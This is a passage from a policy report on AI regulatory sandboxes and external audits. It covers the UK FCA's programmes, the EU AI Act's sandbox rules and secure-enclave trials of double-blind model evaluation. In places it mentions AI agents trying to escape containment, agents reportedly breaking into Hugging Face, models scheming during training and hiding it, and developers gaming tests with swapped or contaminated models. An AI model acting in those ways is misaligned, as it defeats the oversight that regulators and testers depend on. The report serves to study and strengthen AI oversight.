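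A few months after a second pilot cohort, the FCA put a permanent version out to tender. The FCA's *Provision of a Digital Test Environment* (2022) records that NayaOne, a small London company that rents testing environments to banks and regulators, won the contract from a field of three bidders. The price was £1,023,660 for three years, with two optional further years at £323,200 each. The FCA gave cost 40 per cent of the marks and divided the rest among thirteen features, weighting the data marketplace most heavily. Neither security nor isolation was among the thirteen, although the FCA may have made security a basic condition of bidding.

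### Adding AI

In November 2026 the FCA reported that 37 per cent of applications to its regulatory sandbox and its advice service for innovators involved AI, up from 31 per cent in 2025. AI was the most common technology in these applications. Applications show what firms want to build, not what the FCA has tested.

The FCA now runs two programmes specifically for AI. The Supercharged Sandbox, for firms still experimenting, adds computing power to NayaOne's platform. The FCA accepted 22 of 132 applicants for the first cohort, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. It received 199 applications for the second, which started in July 2026. The FCA says the second cohort has 21 organisations, but its published list has 19 entries, one of them a partnership with Amazon.

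The chipmaker Nvidia provides computing and software, and NayaOne's *Inside the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox Showcase* names Amazon's cloud business as another collaborator. Anthropic supplies its model Claude, the coding tool Claude Code and the office assistant Claude Cowork for the second cohort.

AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use AI with real customers. They work with FCA staff and Advai, a London company that tests AI systems. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* divides the work into three phases: discovery, validation of the firm's framework, and testing of the system. Seven firms took part in the first cohort, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and eight joined the second in April 2026. Testing should finish by the end of the year, and the FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027.

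| What the FCA gets | Supplier | Price, excluding VAT |
|---|---|---|
| Platform for the digital and Supercharged Sandboxes | NayaOne | £1,023,660 for three years, plus two optional years at £323,200 each |
| Synthetic data on customers' use of several kinds of financial service | BigSpark | £117,000 |
| Computing power and AI software | Nvidia | None announced |
| Claude and its tools | Anthropic | None announced |
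| Technical support for AI Live Testing | Advai | £280,560 |

The prices for NayaOne, BigSpark and Advai come from the FCA's contract notices, including one for the synthetic data (FCA, 2025). The FCA called its arrangement with Nvidia a "collaboration", both in the Nvidia announcement and in the one about Anthropic's "support". It did not give a price in either announcement, or say who bears the cost or what the supplier gets in return. The companies may be giving their products away or selling them at a discount, or the FCA may be paying in full.

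The platform costs about £340,000 a year. Another regulator could not use that figure to budget for a copy of the programme, because it leaves out the FCA's own staff, as well as the computing power and the AI model, which could easily cost more than the platform.

The environment is secure in a limited sense. *NayaOne's AI Sandbox*, the company's entry in a UK government catalogue, describes a setting with no connection to the regulator's or the firm's networks, so a failed experiment can't damage a bank's live systems. Software inside the sandbox may still be able to reach the internet, and participants who use Claude presumably need a connection to wherever it runs. This arrangement suits firms trying out ideas, but containing an agent that actively looked for a way out would require much stronger isolation.

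AI Live Testing comes closer to an audit because outside specialists look at real systems, but firms still volunteer for it. Respondents to the FCA's consultation on the scheme asked it to keep the testing separate from supervision, according to Finadium's *Firms think UK FCA's AI Live Testing could help overcome "PoC paralysis"*. The request is understandable, because Fahy had found that sandbox firms trusted the FCA's innovation staff far more than its enforcement officers, and a firm will admit more to someone who can't punish it. But strict separation would prevent the FCA's testers from telling its supervisors about a serious fault. A sensible rule would let firms discuss ordinary problems in confidence but require testers to tell supervisors about anything already harming customers.

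### Suppliers the regulator may have to judge

Suppose a bank's agent, built on Claude, sends customers' money to the wrong people. The FCA supervises the bank, not Anthropic, but it would have to decide whether the bank was careless or the model was unfit for the job. If it blamed the model, it would be criticising a company that helps to run one of its flagship programmes. It might hesitate to do that, and the bank's lawyers could claim it had hesitated even if it hadn't.

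The FCA may also gain direct authority over such companies. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, and the FCA then shares responsibility for overseeing it. Large cloud and AI companies are obvious candidates.

Dependence on one supplier can also distort the sandbox itself. Firms that spend five months building on one company's model may well stay with it, so the FCA could give that company an unintended advantage in the market. FCA staff would also learn most about the faults and behaviour of that one model. If a supplier runs the machines used for testing, it may be able to see the tests.

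Advai's position raises a different concern because the FCA relies on the company for expertise. In June 2025 the FCA (2025) gave it a £100,000 contract for "discovery work and options to build testing and evaluation regimes". On 8 July, six days before that contract ended, the FCA invited bids for the AI Live Testing work. It wanted a supplier to help explore ways of evaluating AI and contribute to publications on the subject, according to its tender notice, *AI Live Testing Support* (2025). Advai won the work. It also has a contract worth about £448,000 to test a system the FCA is building for itself, according to Stotles' *Project Libra*, a listing on a procurement website.

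Advai sells automated AI testing and has been helping the FCA decide what good AI testing looks like. Even with the best intentions, it might naturally favour methods it already sells. There is no evidence that Advai did anything improper. The FCA held an open competition, gave quality 70 per cent of the marks, and recorded that it had prepared a conflicts assessment. The final price in the FCA's contract notice was about a quarter below the FCA's estimate. But Advai probably knew better than its rivals what the FCA wanted, because of its earlier contract.

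In the FCA's defence, it has few alternatives. It can't make its own chips or train a leading AI model, and it would learn little from a sandbox without the models that firms use. Few companies can test advanced AI systems well, and most of them also want to sell to banks. The FCA also doesn't judge products in the Supercharged Sandbox.

This is a good defence of a programme that gives guidance, because if Anthropic's involvement skews the advice slightly, firms can get other advice and the public loses little. An audit is different because the regulator does pass judgment, so a supplier with an interest in the result should not run the test, see the questions beforehand or choose the method. The FCA could prepare for audits now at modest cost. It could publish what Nvidia and Anthropic provide and on what terms, offer participants models from at least two developers, and bar suppliers from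 looking at participants' work. It could also bar a company that helps to write a testing standard from selling services to help firms comply with it for a year or two.

### Hong Kong, Singapore and India

Other financial regulators divide the costs differently. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the territory's central bank, opened a sandbox for generative AI in 2024 with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park that has its own supercomputing centre. Because the government owns the machines, the sandbox does not depend on a private supplier for computing. The territory's newer sandbox for AI agents involves many technology partners, so its regulators should see a wider range of products than with a single model supplier.

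Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, has run a regulatory sandbox since 2016. It later added a faster route for certain low-risk activities, and since 2022 firms that are first to bring a technology to market have been able to apply for a grant along with their sandbox place. A firm that receives a grant can choose its own suppliers, and the regulator has no obligations to them. The drawback is that each firm has to build its own testing environment from scratch.

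India's plan is closer to the FCA's digital sandbox. In August 2025 a committee of the Reserve Bank of India proposed an AI innovation sandbox where banks and fintech companies could develop and test models. It would be separate from the regulatory sandbox that the Reserve Bank has run since 2019. The committee wanted India's other financial regulators to contribute to the new sandbox and use it too, which would spread the cost over several public budgets and give each regulator a say in how its suppliers are chosen.

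## Laws on AI sandboxes and surveys of how governments apply them

The FCA chose to run its sandboxes and could close them. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to provide at least one AI sandbox, although firms don't have to take part. The original deadline for governments was 2 August 2026, but nine days before it, the EU published an amendment that moved it to 2 August 2027.

### From application to exit report

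Article 57 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties the regulator and the firm have to each other (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, text as amended in 2026). Article 58 covers the conditions of entry and leaves the details to the European Commission, the EU's executive (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 58*).

Those details first appeared in December 2025 in a draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/* (2025). The Commission adopted the final version on 10 November 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/2487 and published it the next day, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian record of EU legislation. The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, changed in several places between the two versions, so a firm should check details from the draft against the adopted articles.

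Suppose the lender with the loan agent wants to use an EU sandbox before launch. Under the Act, the lender is the agent's "provider" because it puts the system into service under its own name. It can apply alone or in partnership with others, including the developer of the underlying model. A joint application would be sensible because only the developer has the weights.

Under the draft, a system qualifies only if it is not yet on the market or in service, or if the firm is about to change it substantially. An agent that had already been refusing applicants for a year would not qualify without such a change. The EU's sandboxes are therefore a form of guidance, and a regulator that wants to audit a system already in use must use other powers.

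The authority must give its decision within three months. The draft lists five things for it to weigh:

- whether the applicant needs a sandbox, because of some legal or practical difficulty
- how much the regulator could learn, and whether the lessons would apply to the rest of the sector
- the benefit to the public
- the maturity and economic viability of the proposal
- how innovative the system is

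Rejected applicants can appeal. Small and medium-sized firms get priority and pay nothing, except for unusual costs that the authority must warn them about. The final recitals extend the same terms to public bodies and allow authorities to charge everyone else the cost of the service.

The lender and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan that sets out the objectives, the timetable and the legal requirements that the project will examine, and records whether the test involves personal data. The draft requires the plan to cover safeguards and the handling of serious incidents only where these are "necessary and appropriate" to the likely risks. The lender must identify, as far as it can, any confidential information in the plan. The draft presumes that the authority may disclose the rest, so the lender has to predict at the start what it will later want to keep confidential.

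Testing may include real customers, with safeguards that the authority and the firm agree on beforehand. The authority keeps all its normal powers throughout. If it finds a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that nobody can effectively reduce, it can suspend the test or remove the firm from the sandbox. It must then inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act.

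The draft gives the authority two months after the project ends to write an exit report. On request, the authority also gives the firm written proof of the activities it completed successfully. Neither document certifies that the system is legal, but inspectors and notified bodies, the organisations that certify products under EU law, must take both "positively into account" and speed up their own assessments "to a reasonable extent". The decision and the exit report could together take five months, not counting any testing.

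### Protection from fines

A firm that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive a fine under the AI Act. Fines for breaching the duties on high-risk systems can otherwise reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). The protection resembles the FCA's no-enforcement letter, but the law provides it, so it does not depend on whether a regulator is willing to sign a letter.

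The protection from fines covers other laws only if the authorities responsible for those laws took an active part in supervising the test and gave guidance. The lender would therefore want the data protection authority and the financial regulator involved from the start. The firm also stays liable for harm to other people, so applicants whom the agent refused because of their ethnic group could still sue.

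The Act's wording leaves two questions open. The sentence on liability covers "providers and prospective providers", but the one on fines mentions only prospective providers, so it may not protect a firm that already sells its system and joins the sandbox to test a new version. The Act also sets no end date for the protection. A firm might argue that guidance it followed in the sandbox still protects it years after launch, while a regulator might reply that the protection covers only the test.

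### What the data protection supervisor wanted changed

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, commented on the draft on 6 March 2026. Its most important comment for a loan agent is about the records used in the test.

Article 59 of the Act lets firms reuse personal data in a sandbox to develop certain systems in the public interest, for example in health care or transport safety. The EDPS pointed out that this permission does not cover other systems. A commercial loan agent probably falls outside Article 59, so the lender would need another legal basis for using past applications. The FCA had a similar problem with its digital sandbox and used synthetic data instead.

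The EDPS asked the Commission to state in a recital that firms still need a legal basis for using personal data. The final recitals contain no such statement. The omission does not change the law, but a small firm could easily assume that a government sandbox comes with permission to use the data. The EDPS also wanted each sandbox plan to specify the categories of personal data and the safeguards for them, while the draft required the plan to indicate only whether the project used personal data.

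Some of its other comments seem to have had more effect. It doubted that authorities could judge a proposal's "economic viability", and the final recitals discuss a proposal's maturity but not its viability. It also asked for more consultation with the bodies that protect fundamental rights, and the final recitals say that authorities should involve these bodies where a project concerns their work.

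The EDPS suggested sandboxes for particular technologies as well as for particular sectors. Testers in a sandbox for banks might notice that a chatbot invents facts without finding out why, while testers in one for language models could find a cause that also matters to hospitals. This is a good argument, especially where many firms rent the same few models, but the final recitals still mention only sectors.

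### How many countries have a sandbox

*AI regulatory sandboxes*, an April 2026 briefing by Marcelin for the European Parliament's research service, reports EU member states' progress in setting up AI sandboxes as of August 2025. The figures come from Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin. Only Spain had a sandbox operating. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had not announced any plans. These figures add up to 26, one short of the 27 member states.

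Marcelin gives no newer count but describes Spain's progress. The Spanish sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and the country's AI agency, AESIA, drew on the experience to publish guidelines that December. Twelve systems are enough for an agency to learn which parts of the law confuse people, but far too few to determine whether firms that go through a sandbox end up with safer products.

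Many countries had not started, which is unsurprising because fewer than half of European jurisdictions have run even a financial sandbox and, as of April 2026, the Commission had not adopted the detailed rules. Marcelin notes that governments had to design their sandboxes and recruit and train staff without those rules.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave governments another year to open their sandboxes. It says that delays to technical standards and national arrangements made compliance harder than expected. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

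Ahern's count is sixteen months old, and some of the nine countries that were preparing or promising a sandbox may well have opened one since. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator of telecoms and energy networks, describes an EU-funded series of pilots called EUSAiR, scheduled to run from October 2025 to June 2026 with up to 90 uses of AI. The AI Office must keep a public list of planned and existing sandboxes, which should eventually make private counts unnecessary.

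No country is late yet, because the new deadline is eight months away, but a country that waits until the last day will not help firms much. The omnibus postponed the main duties for many high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to 2 December 2027. A firm that applied to a new sandbox on 2 August might wait until 2 November for an answer. It would then have one month to agree on a plan, run its tests and fix any problems before the duties applied. Systems built into products such as medical devices have longer, and EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament's timeline, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

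The omnibus also allows the AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox, mainly for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot). Our lender would not qualify, because it rents its model. Small firms are to get priority, though probably few of them both train a general-purpose model and build products on it.

### The Council recommendation

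EU governments have since agreed on principles for sandboxes in every field. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU, in which national ministers meet, announced a recommendation on 4 December 2026. The recommendation asks member states to set clear conditions on who can take part, who is liable, and how to protect intellectual property and confidential information. It also asks them to have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm.

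The recommendation encourages sandboxes that span several countries, with written agreements on each authority's responsibilities. It also allows temporary exemptions from legal requirements. This goes further than the AI Act's sandboxes, where the requirements still apply and firms are protected only from fines.

None of this is binding. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that the proposal is more ambitious than it looks because it quietly attempts to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That could happen if regulators used what they learned in sandboxes to remove rules that served no purpose. It could also go wrong, because the firms in a sandbox are volunteers with an interest in fewer rules. The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment for its proposal, according to a Dutch government note in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026). The Council wants joint guidance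 on how to evaluate sandboxes, which financial sandboxes never had.

### Texas, Utah and the UK's AI Airlock

Some American states relax their rules more directly. A Texas programme lets a firm test an AI system for up to 36 months while the state waives certain laws and licensing requirements. The firm reports every quarter, and the attorney general cannot take it to court for breaking a waived rule.

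Utah negotiates an agreement with each firm, which may reduce fines or give the firm time to correct a breach. Under one agreement, the company Doctronic can use AI to renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval, once doctors have reviewed the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. This is a sensible way to begin, but reviewing only 250 cases can easily miss a rare and serious error. If the system made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, doctors would have about a 78 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 250.

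The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. Manufacturers, health service staff and the regulator use it to work together on problems that existing medical device rules handle badly, but it does not waive rules. The first pilot selected five technologies, including a tool from the company Newton's Tree that monitors whether a hospital's AI is becoming less accurate. Accuracy can decline long after launch, when an ordinary sandbox test would be over.

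### Uneven capacity and the laxest country

Marcelin warns that fragmented enforcement could leave some national authorities with more resources than others. The Act requires governments to provide "sufficient resources" but does not give a figure. It also says sandboxes should "keep up with demand", while the final recitals let authorities consider their capacity when choosing participants. A popular sandbox could not keep up with demand and also limit participants to match its capacity. An EU authority with as many applicants as the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox would also have to answer all of them within three months.

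The best reply to this criticism is that small countries don't have to build their own sandboxes. The Act lets a government share a sandbox with others or join an existing one, provided its own firms get equivalent coverage. The Commission can supply technical help and tools. Five small countries would probably serve their firms better with one good shared sandbox than with five bad ones, but the Act does not settle who would pay for it and host it.

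Marcelin also notes that firms might choose the least demanding sandbox. The Act makes this more tempting, because taking part in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effects in all the others. A firm could take an easy test in one country and get an exit report that inspectors elsewhere have to treat favourably.

The Commission has tried to limit the differences. Under the draft, authorities only had to take common templates into account. The final recitals expect them to apply the templates and to depart from them only where strictly necessary. Exit reports also don't bind anyone, so an inspector who distrusts one can still investigate the product. There is no evidence so far that firms are seeking out the most favourable sandbox, but only one was running in August 2025, so they had no choice between sandboxes then.

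Authorities that use common templates will all fill in the same headings, but their staff may not know how to test an AI agent. An authority without that expertise might approve a plan with poor tests because nobody noticed the problem, and its exit report would look much like any other.

### Why a firm might not bother

A firm that joins an EU sandbox reveals its problems to an authority that keeps its full powers to act on them, and the documents it gets at the end do not certify anything. The FCA's sandbox could offer an unlicensed start-up a restricted licence, without which it could not trade. An AI developer in the EU usually needs no licence, so it loses less by staying out.

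Even the promise of a faster assessment matters little to many firms, because the Act lets providers assess their own systems for most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including credit scoring. Our lender would not have to wait for a notified body, so a faster one would not help it. Protection from fines would matter more to the lender, but only once the duties on credit scoring begin in December 2027.

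Legal advice is probably a better reason to join. The fintech firms that Fahy interviewed mostly wanted to know whether they could sell their product legally, and the AI Act is new enough that many firms have the same question. Small firms would get the answer free. They might also find it easier to raise money afterwards, if the funding results from the FCA's sandbox also apply to AI sandboxes.

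It will be hard to make the sandboxes more attractive without making the problem of lax countries worse. If an exit report counted as proof of compliance, many more firms would want one, and they would have more reason to seek it where the tests were easiest. The Commission has kept the reward small, which is reasonable while nobody knows how good the national sandboxes will be. It could later increase the reward for firms in sandboxes that have shown they can find faults.

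A large developer with a dangerous model does not need free legal advice, and better incentives are unlikely to persuade it to join a sandbox. Regulators need powers over such companies that do not depend on the companies applying to join.

### Powers to examine advanced models

The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Since then the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents from a model's developer. It can also evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, in particular after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

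To evaluate a model, the AI Office can require access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

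These powers are much closer to audit powers than anything in Articles 57 and 58, and the AI Office may soon need them. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* described incidents at AI labs as the first test of enforcement.

The powers also help with the loan agent. If a national authority cannot finish investigating the lender because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever the office considers relevant. This does not necessarily let the national authority test the model. The two regulators would have to work together to find out whether the discrimination came from the lender's instructions or from the model.

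The Act's article on these evaluations does not explicitly mention model weights. Its phrase "further appropriate technical means" could include analyzing them, but a developer might argue that an interface and the source code are enough. Source code is a poor substitute for the weights because it shows how the developer built and runs the model but not what the model learned in training.

In the United States, executive order 14409 provides for classified testing of advanced models, with up to 30 days' access before release, but developers can decline. Officials who handle state secrets already have vetted staff and secure premises, which should make it easier to protect both the models' weights and the test questions. But outsiders can't check the results, and customers may never hear of a fault that the testers found.

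Thirty days is also short for a team that must learn to operate a new model before testing it thoroughly. The proposed FRONTIER Act is a sign of some interest in a federal law on advanced models, but as a bill it gives testers no access. For now, developers that expect an embarrassing result can refuse to take part, and those most worth testing may be the most likely to refuse.

### What the EU texts leave open

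The table compares the EU's rules with the requirements for auditing the loan agent. It includes the confidentiality duties in Article 78, which apply to both sandboxes and the AI Office.

| Requirement | What the EU texts provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Access | In a sandbox, whatever the plan provides; for general-purpose models, an interface, other technical means and source code | Whether testers can analyse the weights, and how many queries they can make |
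| Secrecy | A duty to protect trade secrets, use adequate cybersecurity and delete data after use | How strongly to protect weights, and how to hide test questions from the developer |
| Isolation | A separate, isolated environment for personal data that firms reuse under Article 59 | How to contain the system under test |
| Realism | Supervised tests in real-world conditions | How closely a simulated test must resemble real use |
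| Records | Secure records of activities, and an exit report | Which versions, questions and actions to log |
| Legal authority | Power to suspend tests, and normal enforcement powers | How much the authority can publish if the firm objects |
| Staff and money | A duty to provide sufficient resources | How much is sufficient |

The rules on publication are a particular weakness because a firm can keep the full exit report private after a bad test. The report becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree. The draft also lets the authority publish key findings that are not confidential, and the EDPS asked the Commission to clarify whether this applies only when the firm has refused to publish the report.

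The biggest gap is technical security. The final recitals only encourage authorities to offer a testing environment or refer firms to one, so a country could open a sandbox with only lawyers, meeting rooms and a secure filing system. Such a sandbox would be dangerously inadequate for testing an agent that might try to escape, though it would be enough for explaining the law to a start-up, and requiring expensive computers for every project of that kind would waste money.

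Article 59 comes closest to requiring isolation, but its purpose is to keep unauthorised people away from personal data. An environment built for that might also stop an agent from escaping, though nobody has to check whether it would. Article 58 includes cybersecurity among the things sandboxes should help to measure, but there it means how well the AI system resists attack, not whether the system can attack others.

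The power to suspend a test does not fill the gap either, because a suspension is an order to the firm and works only if the firm can still switch the system off. A suspension order would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

There are good reasons to keep technical specifications out of a law. They go out of date quickly, and a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours doesn't need the same precautions as an autonomous agent. The EU could put them in the common templates instead, which the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body that brings together the national authorities, can update without a new law. The template for a sandbox plan could include questions about where the weights will be, who can see the test questions, what the system can connect to, and who has checked that it cannot connect to anything else. An authority that couldn't answer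 would have to limit the project to legal advice or send the firm to a sandbox with a suitable testing environment.

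## Trials of secure access to AI models for outside testers

The AI Office can demand access to a developer's model, but the model's weights and the test questions still need to be protected. Since 2024, several organisations have tried to do this with hardware that hides the weights from testers and the test questions from the developer.

### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem with sets. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these hold:

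- owner's secrets ∩ evaluator's needs ≠ ∅
- evaluator's secrets ∩ owner's needs ≠ ∅

In words, each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

The owner's secrets include the model's weights, architecture, training methods, training data and safeguards. Details of the safeguards would help people get around them. An owner may also want to hide which version it is offering, because it could then show testers a safer version than the one it sells. The evaluator needs much of this information. For example, it needs a version without safeguards to find out the worst a model can do. Some conflicts have simple solutions, such as using an arbitrary serial number to identify a version without revealing anything else about it.

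The evaluator mainly wants to hide its questions and scoring methods. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of them. A contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions may not be enough, because they can enter training data by accident. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. Its organisers tested OpenAI's o3 model only on their "semi-private" questions and held back the fully secret ones, partly because every question had to pass through OpenAI's servers.

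### The case for deeper access in 2024

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that testers who can only query a model will miss too much. With white-box access to the model's internal workings, testers can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that cause harmful outputs instead of guessing. They can train the model a little further to check for dangerous abilities it does not normally show, and study it separately from the filters around it. The paper also called for "outside-the-box" access to the training data, source code, documentation and results of the company's own tests.

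As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of leading models had received black-box access and a few documents. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

One paper proposed three ways to give auditors more access while protecting developers' secrets. A developer could offer a remote interface through which testers run any analysis they like but cannot copy the weights, let testers work in a secure room, or rely on legal duties of confidentiality, as companies in other industries do with their auditors. According to the paper's comparison, a good enough remote interface allows every test that white-box access allows, so a regulator would not need a copy of the weights to run them.

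All of these mainly protect the developer, who could still read the testers' questions. Since 2024 engineers have built a way to hide the questions too. Researchers have also begun to measure how much deeper access helps, and the benefit varies a lot between kinds of audit.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud company that opened up the machine would find only scrambled data.

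Encryption doesn't stop the software inside the enclave from sending the data to someone, so the enclave also has to provide proof of which software it is running. This is called attestation. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the hashes together with a new number supplied by the person requesting the proof, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. That person then compares the hashes with those of software they trust. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can compute the expected hash.

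An evaluation with two secretive parties goes like this:

1. The developer and the tester agree on the work, and one of them rents the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special power.
2. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprints and check them.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions to practise on.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs them. The tester uploads the questions and any scoring code. Everything travels encrypted.
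5. Each side reviews the code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the code and sends the result only to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive it.
7. The enclave shuts down and erases what it held.

The code review is difficult because the code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. These operations cannot send data out of the enclave, so the tester can approve code it cannot read without exposing its questions.

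The result still leaves the enclave, so it matters who gets it. A developer who received the model's full answers could often guess the questions, and a tester who received detailed readings of the model's internals might reconstruct part of the model.

A cloud company and a chip manufacturer could also defeat the protection by working together, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype on Amazon's cloud, lists some of these attacks. The prototype's fingerprints cover the enclave's basic software, so users can refuse a version with a known security flaw.

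### A rehearsal with GPT-2

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this kind of collaboration, ran a trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old and openly available model, in place of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, using an Nvidia H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) to support this kind of protection.

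With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers took 71 seconds of that to move the files, run the test and return the result. The participants spent the rest of the time writing the evaluation and getting both sides to approve it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a less precise figure of "under two hours" for running the evaluation.

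Beers and Toner conclude that a government body and an AI company can negotiate and enforce shared control over an evaluation. The trial supports this, because each side could block any computation and the enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only code that both sides had approved.

But the model and the questions were public, so neither side was risking secrets, and nobody in charge of security at Anthropic had to decide whether to risk the company's most valuable property. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not reach the main goal of protecting real secrets. Anthropic could also read the institute's evaluation code, and the researcher running the test could see the model's architecture.

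Beers and Toner thought that the basic research problems were solved and only engineering remained before the method could handle the largest models. According to the trial's own report, however, researchers still need to study whether the timing of messages between many GPUs could reveal facts about a model.

The need for the model owner's consent is a more serious limit for a regulator. In all of OpenMined's projects up to then, the owner could refuse any question, so a company with something to hide could refuse the test that would reveal it, however good the hardware. Beers and Toner suggest legislation as a backstop.

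### Gemini and the unseen questions

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported a larger trial, in which outsiders tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave. This time both the model's weights and the test questions really were secret.

In one of the two sets of tests, AVERI, an auditing nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, used prompts from AILuminate, a set of safety tests maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In the other set, the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

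According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers to its prompts, and it then gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a score, so the public learned that the method works but nothing about whether the model is safe.

Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is probably true, but AVERI had to take some of it on trust. Trask and colleagues are open about the reasons:

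- The code that ran the model included proprietary parts that Google could not easily replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or limit it to approved operations.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same fingerprint, because each build uses a private signing key.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The enclave also ran on Google's cloud. Enclaves are usually said to keep data safe unless the cloud company conspires with the chip manufacturer. That assurance is weaker when the cloud company is also the company being tested.

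AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it, which was reasonable for a first trial with a willing partner. There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts. A regulator auditing a company it suspects of cheating should ask for stronger safeguards. It could rent the enclave from a different cloud company, as the 2024 trial did, and have someone other than the developer verify the attestation. The developer would then have to put its weights in another company's data centre. Enclaves are designed to make that safe, but a cautious security team might still need persuading.

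Model size is another problem. Google describes Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and the trial ran it on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, or at least 13 such GPUs. Trask and colleagues say that leading models are growing beyond that size and that the next step is encrypted GPU clusters. Speed is a smaller problem, because an enclave slows computation by less than 5 per cent. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort.

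An enclave also does not prove that the model inside it is the one customers use, so a developer could swap in a fairer version for the test. Beers and Toner list protection against such swaps as a possible feature of future systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors develop statistical signatures of the model they tested and check for them in the model on sale.

For an audit of the loan agent, the enclave would also need to protect a third party, the lender, whose customer records are secret from both the regulator and the developer. There is some precedent in medical AI, where MLCommons has a platform for testing models on hospitals' data without moving it out of the hospital, and has separately tested encrypted imaging models in one of Google's enclaves.

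### Seeing the internals and the training

The Gemini trial gave testers secrecy but only black-box access. Tinfoil (2026), a company whose platform runs software in enclaves, describes a proposed design that would give deeper access. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, wants auditors to be able to record and alter a model's internal activity during a test, while controls limit and monitor the data they take out. Because this is a supplier's account of a proposal, it is not evidence that a leading developer would agree to it.

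Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that auditors should also examine how a model was trained. A model might start to scheme against its developers partway through training and then learn to hide it, and a test of the finished model would then find nothing. Apollo wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions of the model, the training data, and records of what the developer did when it saw warning signs.

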